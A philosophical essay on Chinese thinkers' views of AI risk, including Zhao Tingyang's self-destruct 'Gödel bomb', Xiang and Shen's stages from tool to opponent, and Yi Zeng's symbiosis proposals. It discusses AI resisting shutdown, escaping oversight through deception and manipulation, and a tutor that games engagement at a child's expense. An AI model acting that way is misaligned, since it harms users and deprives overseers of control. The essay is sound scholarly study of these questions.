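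A later part of the same chapter supports Song better. Zhuangzi observes that people who sleep in a damp place wake up with a bad back, and asks whether this is true of a loach. People eat meat and deer eat grass. Men thought Mao Qiang and Lady Li the most beautiful of women, but fish that saw them dived to the bottom. He asks which of these creatures knows the right place to live, the right food or true beauty. The passage is non-anthropocentric, and it's a good argument against treating human taste as the measure of everything, but it gives us little reason to feel safe. If every kind of being has its own standard, an AI may have one too, and what suits the AI may be bad for people, as the loach's damp home is.

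### Change and self-cultivation

Song also attributes the lack of panic to a high tolerance for uncertainty. She reads the *Book of Changes* as teaching that constant change is the basic fact about the universe, whereas much European philosophy looked for a fixed state of being. She also cites Zhuangzi's dislike of rigidity and the Buddhist teaching that nothing lasts. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out." Wilhelm explains that every situation is a stage, so even in the worst of times people can plant the seed of a new situation.

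This is sound advice for floods, bankruptcies and bad governments, from which people recover. Wilhelm assumes that someone survives to do the planting. Extinction would also be a change, but no human would see the next stage. Song herself notes that the Confucian use of the book stresses anticipating and managing change, and people who anticipate a dangerous change usually prepare for it or try to prevent it.

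Song argues that in all three traditions, social good begins with self-cultivation, in which individuals restrain and examine themselves. She concludes that people should look inward before they blame the machines, because they cannot create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves. In the introduction, she adds that AI learns from what people do, so a better humanity would supply "healthy learning data".

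This argument has some merit. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then adjust them according to human judgements, so human faults can enter the models directly. But good examples don't guarantee that a system will acquire the values that people see in them. The remedy is also slow, because in these traditions becoming a sage takes a lifetime and few people manage it. If safe AI depends on widespread moral improvement, the current state of humanity is a reason for more alarm about AI.

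### Restrain it or befriend it

Song draws two conclusions about AI that are in tension. Song first argues that AI is not a "natural" development, so people should guide and sometimes suppress it out of respect for natural ways of life. In the next paragraph, Song says that AI may be one more super-being, like the immortals of Daoism, and that some scholars are thinking of it as a companion or friend.

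The part about companions can be reconciled with restraint. Song's introduction credits it to Chenyang Li, who starts from a saying of the Confucian philosopher Mencius about loving one's parents, caring for people and appreciating things. Li would class AI as a thing to appreciate and use, and would give it a higher rank only if it could make ethically relevant decisions. Such a companion ranks low, and people remain in charge of it.

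Fei Gai, a specialist in Daoist esoteric practice, likens AI to the immortals, whom people do not supervise. She expects superintelligence to help people reach transcendence sooner, suggests that the Daoist hierarchy of celestial beings may need a new class of "Digital Celestials", and doubts that trying to give such an intelligence human values would be productive. Restraining AI while it is a tool and welcoming it once it becomes a super-being might combine the two views, but people would then relax their control just as the AI became strong enough to make control matter.

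The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, a report on an August 2020 workshop, explains why Gai finds immortals a hopeful model. In her account, Western stories tend to portray supernatural beings as either superior gods or hostile monsters, while Chinese mythology often presents them as benign neighbours who may bless those who treat them well. Humans can also become deities, so no permanent barrier separates the two.

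That last point counts against the comparison with AI. A Daoist immortal (*xian*) is usually a transformed human being, someone who had parents and a teacher and spent years on breathing, diet and elixirs. Ge Hong, the fourth-century author of the *Baopuzi*, adds a moral requirement. He reports that a candidate for heavenly immortality needed 1,200 good deeds in succession, and that a single bad one after the 1,199th sent him back to zero. An AI could reach superhuman ability without passing any such test of character. The model fits enhanced human beings much better, and the Berggruen report touches on that possibility when it mentions Elon Musk's proposal to join brains to computers.

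Daoists also dealt with many spirits they did not trust. Ge Hong warns travellers that old creatures in the mountains can take human shape, and advises them to wear a large mirror on their backs, which will show the creature's true form. The *Demon Statutes of Nüqing*, an early code of the Celestial Masters, the first organized Daoist church, lists demons by name so that believers can make a demon harmless by calling out its name. The church's priests carried registers of the spirit generals they could summon, and used them to drive out the demons they blamed for disease.

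So the religion offers two models for dealing with powerful non-human beings: friendship with immortals of proven character, and identification, binding and expulsion for spirits whose character is bad or unknown. An AI whose goals nobody can check belongs with the unknown spirits, and for them the priests' practice supports Song's advice to guide and suppress. But a priest could give orders to a demon because he acted as an official of a heavenly government stronger than the demon, and people facing a superintelligence would have no such backing.

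### Doubts that machines would get that far

Before she mentions immortals, Song gives a simpler reason for the lack of panic, which is that many Chinese philosophers were "simply not convinced" that machine intelligence would exceed that of humans. This forecast doesn't depend on non-anthropocentrism, since somebody who puts human beings at the centre of the universe could also make it.

Robin Wang, a contributor to the book, thought AI was far from human intelligence, which in her view copes with constant change and a future nobody can fully predict. Fenghe Liu went further and argued from Buddhist premises that machines can never have a consciousness of their own, because they only extend what people can do.

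Recent test results count against this forecast. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026) that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found several models matching or exceeding human baselines on doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and reasoning across text and images. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% within a year. These results don't show that the models are superintelligent, but they make it much harder to assume that machines will stay behind people. Liu could reply that the models are not conscious, and he may be right, but a system doesn't have to be conscious to outthink people, so his argument doesn't rule out the danger.

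It is easier to be calm about a superior being that one never expects to meet. If Chinese philosophers no longer doubt that such a being will arrive, the other explanations for why they fear AI less have to account for more than they did in 2020.

### Co-becoming

In her later work on *gongsheng*, or "co-becoming", Song turns from the rank of human beings to their nature. In *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming*, Gardels quotes her doubts that any individual is self-contained and autonomous. A person becomes who she is through relatives, food, language and surroundings, and she changes them in turn. Song hopes the idea will inspire reverence and care for other creatures and even inorganic things.

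Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief, discusses nature and society but not AI. The idea extends to AI fairly easily, though. People make AI out of human writing, and those who use it every day begin to write, work and perhaps think differently. If each side partly makes the other, it is a mistake to picture them as two separate parties, one of which must control the other. Mutual influence describes the relationship more accurately than the picture of AI as an alien invader.

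The idea of co-becoming does little to specify who benefits. Two beings can each be embedded in the other while one holds nearly all the power. Dogs and people have shaped each other for thousands of years, which is also co-becoming, yet people decide which dogs may breed. Many dogs have pleasant lives, but few people would accept a dog's position.

Song compares *gongsheng* with convivialism, a French movement that also starts from interdependence but insists on each individual's freedom to develop. She concedes that the Chinese idea suffers from a "general shortage of intellectual resources" for strong individuality or for personal rights against the authorities. She has human authorities in mind, but the shortage would matter even more if the authority were a superintelligence, because people would need a principle for deciding when to refuse. She suggests that they look for it in convivialism.

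### Zhao Tingyang's self-destruct mechanism

One contributor to Song's own book, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, regards superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* compares him to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the subject famous. Zhao sets out minimum conditions for surviving superintelligence. Energy must be almost unlimited, so that people and machines do not have to fight over it. The machine must carry a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to alter its own programming. The world also needs a new political order, which Zhao calls *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), with the authority to restrain dangerous technology everywhere.

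Zhao models the bomb on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Zhao hopes for a self-destruct command that an AI could not reason its way around, and that even an attempt to delete it would trigger. He presents the idea as a sketch and recognizes that a sufficiently clever machine might find a way past it, and that destroying the machine could also ruin people who had come to depend on it for survival. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses a "Gödel bomb" that appears to be the same device and reports that its proposer has given it up. Yang would prefer a superintelligence that treats human beings as ends and shuts itself down when they tell it to, without arguing or copying itself. That would be ideal,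 but it assumes that somebody has already solved the alignment problem.

Zhao's more reliable safeguard is a ban on developing any AI capable of self-reflection, which Song's introduction says he wants. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhou confirms that Zhao sees the danger in self-consciousness rather than in AI's present abilities. This may be too narrow, since an AI could competently pursue a harmful goal without reflecting on itself.

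Zhao's principle is awkward for Song's account because it comes from the *Book of Changes*, which Song uses to explain why Chinese thinkers accept change. Zhao takes from the book the idea of *shengsheng*, the continued flourishing of life, and concludes that people must not create a technology that could end it. Neither of them is misusing the book, since it can teach people both to expect change and to keep it within limits. But that makes it hard to argue that the classics lead Chinese readers towards calm, especially when some of those readers, such as Zhao, want to install a bomb.

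### Are Chinese people less alarmed?

Song's evidence is what philosophers said in her project, and they disagreed. Chunsong Gan, a Confucian, feared that conscious robots "might assert their physical and mental superiority" to protect their own goals. Song gives no figures for panic about AI, so evidence about the wider public has to come from surveys.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) report the most relevant experiment in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. In a pilot study, 373 people chose among seven pictures of how a person and the environment should influence each other. On a scale where 7 meant that the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. In the main study, 348 participants each read about one imaginary future AI, which might manage a home, help a team at work or protect wildlife,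 and then described their ideal version of it. They rated the importance of control and connection from 1 to 5 and chose between pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with feelings and one without.

| What participants wanted | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of a connection with AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
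| Prefer an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer interaction on terms made by the AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These large differences fit Song's description of people who can imagine AI as a companion. About half of the Chinese participants were willing to let the AI set the terms. The gap on control is small, though. Cultural group accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers, compared with 17% for connection, and Ge and colleagues note that the Chinese average still reflects a desire for control.

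The researchers also did not ask about fear or have participants imagine an AI that might harm people or escape their control, so a participant who wants a friendly household assistant with feelings could still be terrified of superintelligence. The Chinese sample was younger, more male and higher on its country's income scale than the American ones. The differences in responses remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they acknowledge that other differences between the samples could explain the result.

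Ge and colleagues explain the pattern through two models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and in charge of them, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings. The researchers mention philosophical traditions as one origin of the interdependent model, but they did not measure whether participants knew or believed any of that philosophy. African Americans cared significantly more about connection than European Americans did, and Daoism is unlikely to be the reason, which suggests that the philosophy isn't necessary.

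Newer surveys show a wide gap between Chinese and American respondents in general attitudes to AI. IT之家 reports that in the AI Index, 84% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products and services, compared with 38% of Americans. In an Edelman survey, 72% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compares reactions to traffic surveillance in China, Europe and the United States. Perceived risk and acceptance did not differ by region for conventional cameras, but Chinese participants saw less risk in AI-run systems and accepted them more readily than the others did.

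The usual explanations for the gap are practical. IT之家 cites Bloomberg's view that Chinese people also see the risks, but differ from Americans over whether they will share in the benefits and whether technology companies obey the government. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts from the different job prospects of young people in the two countries. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, suggests everyday usefulness, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. The last resembles the acceptance of change that Song describes, but forty years of very fast economic growth would explain it without the *Book of Changes*. Income seems to matter outside China too. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center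 survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, in which job fears and trust in AI varied sharply by income.

The two publics may have different technologies in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by IT之家, calls China "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled". He means that China is enthusiastic about putting AI into factories, schools and hospitals but less preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people in every area. Someone who associates AI with hospital scanners can be very optimistic about it without having any view on superintelligence.

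None of these surveys shows that philosophy causes Chinese optimism, and we have some reason to doubt that it is the main cause. Song says that the human-centred mindset is still prevalent in industrializing China but has softened somewhat in developed countries. If so, non-anthropocentrism can't easily explain why the Chinese public is the calmer of the two. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk put the point more harshly to Noema, saying that the old Asian worldview "has been lost where it originated". A proper test would have to compare people within China who have similar incomes and similar trust in the government, and find out whether those who hold the old ideas are less afraid of a superintelligence.

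## Xiang Anling and Shen Yang on uniting nature, humanity and intelligence

Writers on the environment had already extended *tian ren he yi* to cover forests and rivers. In *“天人智一”与人机共生进化*, Xiang and Shen (2025) extended it to AI by replacing the character *he*, "join", with *zhi*, "intelligence", to make *tian ren zhi yi*, roughly "heaven, humanity and intelligence as one". Both work in schools of journalism, Xiang at Minzu University of China and Shen at Tsinghua University. Their paper appeared in the social science journal of Xi'an Jiaotong University.

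Shen's team used the slogan before the 2025 paper, in Tsinghua University's *AIGC发展研究* (2024), a deck of about two hundred slides on AI-generated content. The slides presented it as an "ultimate goal" in which AI would solve problems that people cannot, such as the origin of consciousness, and do enough of the world's work to leave everyone time for a poetic life. The team described AI as a powerful tool and an extension of human wisdom, which left little room for conflict among nature, humanity and intelligence. In the 2025 paper, however, AI may acquire aims of its own.

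### Benefit as the driving force

Xiang and Shen begin by saying that, over four industrial revolutions, people went from depending on machines physically to relying on them psychologically. They say artificial general intelligence now threatens human "subjectivity", by which they mean people's position as the ones who act and decide. They ask how people can keep that position while having a relationship with machines that benefits both sides. To answer this, they draw on ancient Greek philosophy, existentialism, Kant and Confucian thought, but not Daoism.

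Xiang and Shen argue that benefit is the main force that makes people and machines evolve together, and they distinguish four types of symbiosis by who benefits. Three of the names come from biology, but they use two of these more narrowly than biologists do.

| Type | Xiang and Shen's meaning | Difference from biology |
|---|---|---|
| Commensalism | Only people gain | The side that gains is always human |
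| Parasitism | The machine grows stronger and turns on people | The parasite is always the machine |
| Mutualism | Both gain, which is the ideal | None |
| Antagonistic symbiosis | The relationship has "negative externalities" | In biology, often just another name for parasitism |

The scheme therefore has no category for people who exploit a machine with interests of its own. The fourth type also doesn't follow the rule that defines the other three, which are distinguished by which of the two partners gains. An externality, in economics, is a cost that falls on somebody outside the deal.

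Sun Guozhu's *共生概念的哲學考察*, a study of *gongsheng* in modern Buddhist thought, gives a reason for keeping a hostile type of symbiosis anyway. Sun thinks the idea's greatest strength is that it exists amid sharp contradiction. Two parties who fight but have to share a world are still living together. That is a reasonable use of the word, although it removes most of the comfort that "symbiosis" usually brings.

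It is harder to say what could count as a benefit to a machine. An organism benefits when it survives and reproduces. More data, computing power or copies might count as benefits to an AI, but the company that owns it usually collects the profit, and the scheme does not include the company.

### One tutor, four relationships

In the slides on its plans for AI in education, Shen's team promises to take learners from low ability to high and eventually to "extraordinary" ability. The team also estimates that AI could replace about half of a teacher's work, though it calls this estimate rough. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl uses an AI tutor of this kind to learn algebra.

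If the student learns to solve equations and the tutoring program doesn't change, the relationship is commensal. If the company also uses her mistakes to improve the program's explanations, the relationship is mutual, at least in the limited sense that the program gets better at tutoring.

It becomes parasitic if the company rewards the program for the time she spends on it. The program then learns to give her the answers, because pupils come back for answers. It becomes more capable through her sessions while her algebra gets worse. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes systems like this, which extend their own usefulness by "suggesting three more things you can do" with them. Tang's test of a good system is whether it withdraws once people can manage without it.

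The antagonistic case must involve somebody outside the pair. For example, the school might dismiss its mathematics teacher because most pupils now have the tutor, leaving the boy whose family can't afford it with nobody to ask.

The same program could fit any of these descriptions, and the girl might enjoy the parasitic version most. Her parents could find out which one she has by testing her without the tutor. The benefit analysis is useful because it shows them what to check.

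### From tool to opponent

Xiang and Shen also expect the machine's position to change over time. They describe four stages:

1. The machine is a subordinate tool made to resemble people.
2. It becomes their equal, a "co-human".
3. It becomes "superhuman", and competes with people while the two sides still depend on each other.
4. It becomes an opponent, an "alien human".

Xiang and Shen call the critical moment when dominance shifts from humans to machines a "potential singularity". They argue that a self-aware machine may make its own benefit its main objective. Human interests would then shrink, and humans and machines might even swap the roles of master and subordinate.

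The stages conflate a machine's ability with its goals, which can vary separately. A chess program plays far better than any human and is still a tool. A machine could also work against people without ever having been their equal in most respects.

Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, objects more generally to the view that AI progresses steadily from imitating people to matching them and then surpassing them. Yang compares its development to a rock that has cracked but not split apart. One of the breaks comes when AI turns from a tool into an agent, and another when a superintelligent agent becomes a knower in its own right. If Yang is right, people can't count on a long period of equality in which to negotiate terms before AI surpasses them.

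Self-awareness is also a poor warning sign, for the same reason that applied to Zhao Tingyang's proposed ban on self-reflective AI. The parasitic tutor is at the first stage and is not self-aware, but it already gains while harming a child because of what the company trained it to maximize.

### Four measures

Xiang and Shen offer the new unity as a possible solution and attach four measures to it. The measures' names are cryptic, but the tutor example helps explain them.

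"Process-oriented outcomes" means that people are deeply involved in how an AI reaches its results, rather than just receiving them. The girl would work through each step herself, and her teacher could see what the program had told her. This is the best of the four because a tutor that only hands out answers could not meet it.

The "normalization of anomalies" combines openness to new technology with control of its risks. Presumably this means people should expect AI to behave oddly at times and deal with each case without banning the technology. That works if somebody investigates the odd behavior. The name unfortunately resembles "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined to describe how NASA staff grew used to damaged seals on the space shuttle's boosters before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. A policy of treating anomalies as normal needs a rule for deciding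 which ones should stop a project, and the abstract doesn't include one.

The third measure is to translate one sense into another, which Xiang and Shen hope will produce emotional and even spiritual "resonance" between people and machines. A tutor might turn a curve on a graph into a rising and falling tone, so that the girl hears the shape of an equation. Yet according to the 2024 slides, AI can at present only simulate emotions, though people will feel that it has them. In that case, only the girl would feel the resonance. The feeling may help her learn, but it would also make it easier for a badly designed tutor to keep her at the screen.

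The last measure, "centralizing equal rights", is meant to prevent technological "hegemony". It most likely concerns equality among people, since equality between people and machines would contradict Xiang and Shen's conclusion. On this reading, the goal is that no company or country can use AI to dominate the rest, and that the boy without a tutor gets one too.

### A unity with a senior partner

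Xiang and Shen conclude that humans "should always remain the primary entity" in the relationship, however far machines develop and even if they become conscious. The machine therefore has to do all the yielding. In older versions of the unity, people had to do most of it, by living up to heaven or going along with it.

One member of a unity can rank above the others without contradiction. Zhang Zai's cosmic family also had ranks, but he placed heaven and earth highest and had human beings serve them. No member of that family ranked first merely by claiming to.

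In *从宗教的“天人合一”到哲学的“天人合一”*, Ren (2026) distinguishes two early philosophical versions of the unity of heaven and humanity. Confucians held that each person could reach the way of heaven through moral cultivation, while Daoists placed both heaven and humanity beneath the Dao. The Daoist version could more easily include AI as a third member. But none of the three would then be primary, which may be one reason it would not suit Xiang and Shen. The Confucian version would require AI to cultivate itself morally, which is much more demanding than giving way to people.

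The word *zhi* raises a similar difficulty. It is the old word for wisdom, and Mencius made it one of four basic virtues, the one that lets a person tell right from wrong. In that sense, *zhi* is something people have, and Shen's team still used it that way when they called AI an extension of human wisdom. The paper instead treats *zhi* as separate from people and places it alongside heaven and humanity, a position that no earlier human product held, not even writing or the plough.

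Xiang and Shen also differ from Song in insisting on human primacy. Song finds reason for calm in the idea that human beings were never the measure of everything, while Xiang and Shen treat the gradual undermining of anthropocentrism as part of the danger. Anyone who cites both as evidence of a single Chinese view of AI overlooks this disagreement about its central premise.

Xiang and Shen may hold to human primacy partly because of their field. The United Nations University's *How Chinese Communication Scholars Understand Human-machine Relationship* finds that Chinese scholars see AI in journalism as a human-guided tool that expands what people can do. Humans can easily keep primacy over a tool like Tencent's Dreamwriter, which published its first automated news story in 2015, because an editor who disliked one of its stories could drop it.

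Putting people first is harder to justify when the machine is conscious. Kant, one of Xiang and Shen's sources, based human dignity on reason and extended the moral law to every rational being, so a machine that could really reason and choose would have a claim to the same respect. Xiang and Shen put people first because machine evolution might otherwise obscure, control or confuse human evolution. This is a fairly strong argument from self-defence for keeping control of machines that threaten people, but it doesn't show that people should come first in every possible case.

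Other Chinese writers have avoided the tension by choosing a side. Sun Kaiqi (2026) proposes a balanced structure with two subjects, human and AI, which would be a unity of equals. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, include "people as the root" and "following nature" among the traditional principles that should guide AI. Xiang and Shen also defend "people as the root", and their slogan would be plainer if it used that phrase.

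### What the phrase adds to benefit

The four types don't draw on the concept of heaven, and ranking mutualism above parasitism doesn't require Zhang Zai's philosophy. Others have reached similar positions through different arguments. Xia (2025), in *人工智能伦理治理范式*, worries that because engineers can't write down all of human common sense, an AI may have to develop values from its own experience, and those values may turn out hostile. Xia therefore wants designers to follow the principles of mutual benefit in what each side needs to survive and mutual recognition of values. Wang and Ma, in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, use evolution and game theory to argue for coexistence.

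Xiang Jiuyu's *走向人机共生的精神文明新形态* (2026) comes closest to the 2025 paper. Both describe a reversal of sovereignty between people and machines as a "potential singularity" and answer it with human-centred values. Xiang Jiuyu's slogan, however, is "harmonious symbiosis" (*hehe gongsheng*). If the argument works equally well with either classical-sounding phrase, it doesn't depend on either of them.

The phrase could still have served a purpose. Yagi (2020), in *共生概念の二類型*, distinguishes two kinds of living together. In one, as in biology and business, each party needs something useful that the other has, and the relationship lasts only as long as that usefulness does. In the other, people want the relationship itself because it means something to them. A belief that nature, humanity and intelligence belong together might support this second kind, and so give the parties a reason to stay together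 after one has stopped being useful.

Xiang and Shen come close to describing a bond that outlasts usefulness when they write about spiritual resonance, but they make benefit the main force behind the process. To account for such a bond, they would have to weaken that claim and explain how a machine could come to value the bond.

### If the machine already dominates

If benefit holds the two sides together, as the benefit analysis assumes, then by the fourth stage a dominant machine that gets nothing from people has no reason to keep the arrangement. The four measures are of little use by then, because people can take part in a process or enforce equal rights only while somebody with power lets them. The machine would also have no reason to accept the demand that humans remain primary.

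One of the 2024 slides discusses human extinction from the viewpoint of what Shen's team call "mirror evolution". They suggest that extinction might be a turning point that makes room for AI to become the earth's main form of intelligent life, though they don't recommend this. The word "unity" rules out little, since nature and intelligence could still coexist quite harmoniously in such a world without humans.

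The best reply is that Xiang and Shen are describing an ideal for people to build, not predicting what machines will do. They write that humans "should" stay primary and that the new harmony "may" become a viable pathway. Zhang Zai's unity also had to be achieved through effort. A hostile superintelligence would violate the ideal without refuting it, as a cruel son violates filial duty without refuting it.

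This reply answers anyone who reads the paper as a forecast, but it also commits the paper to more than its four measures. If people must always remain primary and could not regain that position after losing it, they should not build a machine that could take it from them until they know how to prevent that. The principle would sometimes require halting development, which is hard to reconcile with staying open to innovation and treating anomalies as normal.

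An ideal also has to guide people when its parts conflict. Suppose the tutor becomes conscious and asks the school not to switch it off. It would seem to deserve a hearing as a member of the unity, but the school may refuse under the principle of human primacy. Xiang and Shen put human primacy first whether or not the machine is conscious, so the new phrase would not change the decision even in this case.

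## Yi Zeng's symbiotic society and what it rests on

Xiang and Shen want people to come first however capable machines become. Yi Zeng, the best-known Chinese scientist arguing for symbiosis with superintelligence, thinks people will have to change as well. Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on AI modelled on the brain. He was also one of the experts who worked on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. He thinks people may one day live among machines that are conscious, alive and cleverer than they are. He quotes Wang Yangming and likens future AI to a Daoist "true person", so his work is a good test of how much the classics contribute to a scientist's case for coexistence.

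### Nine kinds of life

In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) call nearly all of today's AI lifeless because it only processes information. They consider AGI and superintelligence, as they define them, to be alive. Their "sustainable symbiotic society" would include both, along with ordinary humans, humans with enhancements such as brain implants, and digital copies of human minds. It would also include animals, plants and artificial versions of each, for a total of at least nine kinds of life.

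Zeng, Lu and Sun call AGI and superintelligence "extensions of natural evolution". Other Chinese philosophers have asked directly whether a machine can be natural in the Daoist sense, but these three use the phrase mainly to advise engineers to borrow from natural intelligence because it took billions of years to form. The phrase is little help in predicting how such systems will behave, since evolution produced the malaria parasite as well as the honeybee.

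The document cites no classical text and mentions neither the Dao nor the unity of heaven and humanity. The closest it comes is a rule that people should not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves. Confucius gave nearly the same rule for dealing with other people, but so did teachers in many other traditions, and Zeng, Lu and Sun don't attribute it to anyone.

They are optimistic largely because they predict that superintelligence will probably be far more empathetic and altruistic than people are. If so, even an AI that nobody managed to align might treat people well.

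### Does empathy come with intelligence?

Zeng, Lu and Sun reason that superintelligence exceeds people in every cognitive function. Social intelligence is one of these functions, and they count empathy and altruism as parts of it. Superintelligence will therefore probably surpass people in both.

The argument depends largely on its definition of superintelligence. If a system must exceed people in empathy to count as a superintelligence, then every superintelligence has empathy. But the definition excludes a system that is better than people at physics, business and war and cares about nobody, and excluding that system doesn't make it any less dangerous.

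The word "empathy" also covers two things. Cognitive empathy, which psychologists also call theory of mind, is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Affective empathy is being moved by what they feel. A con artist needs a lot of cognitive empathy to know which lie a lonely widower will want to believe, but affective empathy would get in the way. Greater intelligence plausibly improves cognitive empathy, but it doesn't obviously bring affective empathy, and altruism depends on what someone is willing to give up for others, not on ability.

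Zeng later made much the same point about theory of mind. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI could use theory of mind to deceive and manipulate people and so escape their oversight. They cite a study in which language models understood false beliefs and induced them in others.

Their account of where morality came from is another reason to doubt the prediction. They follow the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the care mammals give their young. That care gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. Distress at separation and exclusion reinforced it, as did the pleasure of approval and company. On this account, empathy arose from a particular history of caring for family, which machines don't share. Octopuses can solve puzzles and open jars, but they lack that history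 too. Most live alone, and the mothers die around the time their eggs hatch.

Humans may well be the most empathic animals as well as the most intelligent, yet they run factory farms. Zeng and colleagues quote Bostrom as saying that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. They reply that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, while people still have a chance to shape superintelligence. This is a good reply, but it shifts the basis of the argument from what intelligence brings with it to what engineers do.

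Even in 2023, Zeng, Lu and Sun did not rely entirely on the prediction. They wrote a separate principle that developers should build AI to become more empathic and altruistic, which would be unnecessary if those qualities came automatically. By February 2026, Zeng treated the question as open. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says people hope superintelligence will be "superaltruistic" and asks what happens if it is "super-malevolent".

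### The true person in the *Zhuangzi*

A slide from Zeng's lecture *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* presents future AI as a virtuous person in three versions: the exemplary person (*junzi*) of Confucianism, the true person (*zhenren*) of Daoism, and the Buddha. The slide translates *zhenren* as "a man of pure soul" and includes no passage or argument to support any of the three.

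Zeng was aiming for symbiosis before the Daoist true person appeared in his slides. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (2020), he traced the idea to Confucian harmony and also cited the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of *ubuntu*, but he included no Daoist figure. Since the goal of symbiosis can draw equally well on ideas from China, Japan and southern Africa, it doesn't depend on any one of these traditions.

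The main account of the true person is in chapter 6 of the *Zhuangzi*. Chong (2011), in *The Concept of Zhen 真 in the Zhuangzi*, reads many of its descriptions as metaphors for equanimity. The true person enters water without feeling wet and fire without feeling hot, sleeps without dreaming and wakes without worry. He neither delights in life nor hates death.

The chapter distinguishes what heaven does from what people do. Heaven here largely means nature, including the alternation of day and night and of life and death. Zhuangzi then asks how anyone can know that what he calls heaven is not really human, or the reverse. The true person does not "help" heaven with human effort, and in him neither heaven nor the human overcomes the other. Chong reads this as a harmonious balance in which a person fully realizes that he is part of nature.

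In the *Zhuangzi*, the last phrase describes a balance in how one person lives, between what happens of itself and what he does about it. The phrase could easily serve as a motto for coexistence, with AI in the place of heaven or of the human, but the balance it describes isn't an agreement between two species, and a person could achieve it fully while a machine was taking over his country.

Zeng wants an empathic, altruistic AI that cares whether people live, and such a machine fits this figure badly. Later in the chapter, Zi Sanghu dies, and two of his friends sing at his funeral because he has returned to what is true (*zhen*). When a disciple of Confucius objects that this breaks the rules of ritual, they laugh at him. This attitude can be liberating to people thinking about their own deaths, but it would be alarming in a machine responsible for keeping them alive.

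Chapter 6 also ranks mutual help below a condition in which nobody needs it. When a spring dries up and leaves fish stranded on the ground, they keep one another wet with their spit. Zhuangzi remarks that they would be better off forgetting one another in the rivers and lakes, where they would have no need for altruism. A machine that followed this ideal might leave people alone. That could be fine if people still had what they needed to live well without its help, but the machine wouldn't be the devoted helper that Zeng describes.

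Zeng wants engineers to give the machine a strong sense of self and build empathy on top of it, but two of the three figures on his slide represent traditions that try to weaken the sense of self. Chapter 1 of the *Zhuangzi* says that the perfect person has no self, and Buddhists teach that there is no lasting self to find. An AI with little attachment to itself might be safer, because it would have less reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off.

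One line in the chapter does support Zeng: "A true person comes before true knowledge." Zhuangzi means that knowledge is uncertain, so only someone with the right attitudes can be said to have true knowledge. Applied to AI, this suggests that developers should settle a system's character before they increase its powers, as Zeng recommends. It also counts against the 2023 prediction that greater intelligence would produce good character.

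### Wang Yangming's four sentences

Zeng makes more use of Wang Yangming, whose *Instructions for Practical Living* is the only Chinese classic among the 2025 paper's 57 references. Late in life, Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences: the substance of the mind has neither good nor evil; good and evil appear when intentions move; innate knowing (*liangzhi*) knows good and evil; and doing good and removing evil is *gewu*. *Gewu* is usually translated as "the investigation of things", but for Wang it meant putting one's conduct right in actual affairs.

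Zeng and colleagues apply the first three sentences to machines. Before training, an AI has neither good nor evil. Training on human data gives it both. Developers then use human feedback to teach it to know good from evil, but this fails because today's systems process information without understanding it. In his 2020 slides, Zeng gave the example of Chinese food-delivery companies, whose software set ever shorter delivery times and penalized late riders, although speeding through traffic could kill them. Zeng commented that such systems "do not know what it means to kill people".

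The example is good, but the comparison with the first of Wang's four sentences is weak. Ye (2024), in *王阳明“无善无恶心之体”思想重释*, explains that scholars have argued about that sentence more than the other three. Some take it to mean that the mind is supremely good, and others that it is free of attachment. Ye adds two further meanings, that the mind doesn't display the content of its goodness until something stirs it, and that it then naturally knows right from wrong. On Ye's account, the mind is the source of goodness from the start.

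An untrained neural network has nothing comparable to the innate knowing that Wang says is in the mind even before it shows itself. The network is blank, because its connections usually start with random strengths. If Wang is right that people can be moral because they have this knowing, there is reason to doubt that a machine without it could become moral through training.

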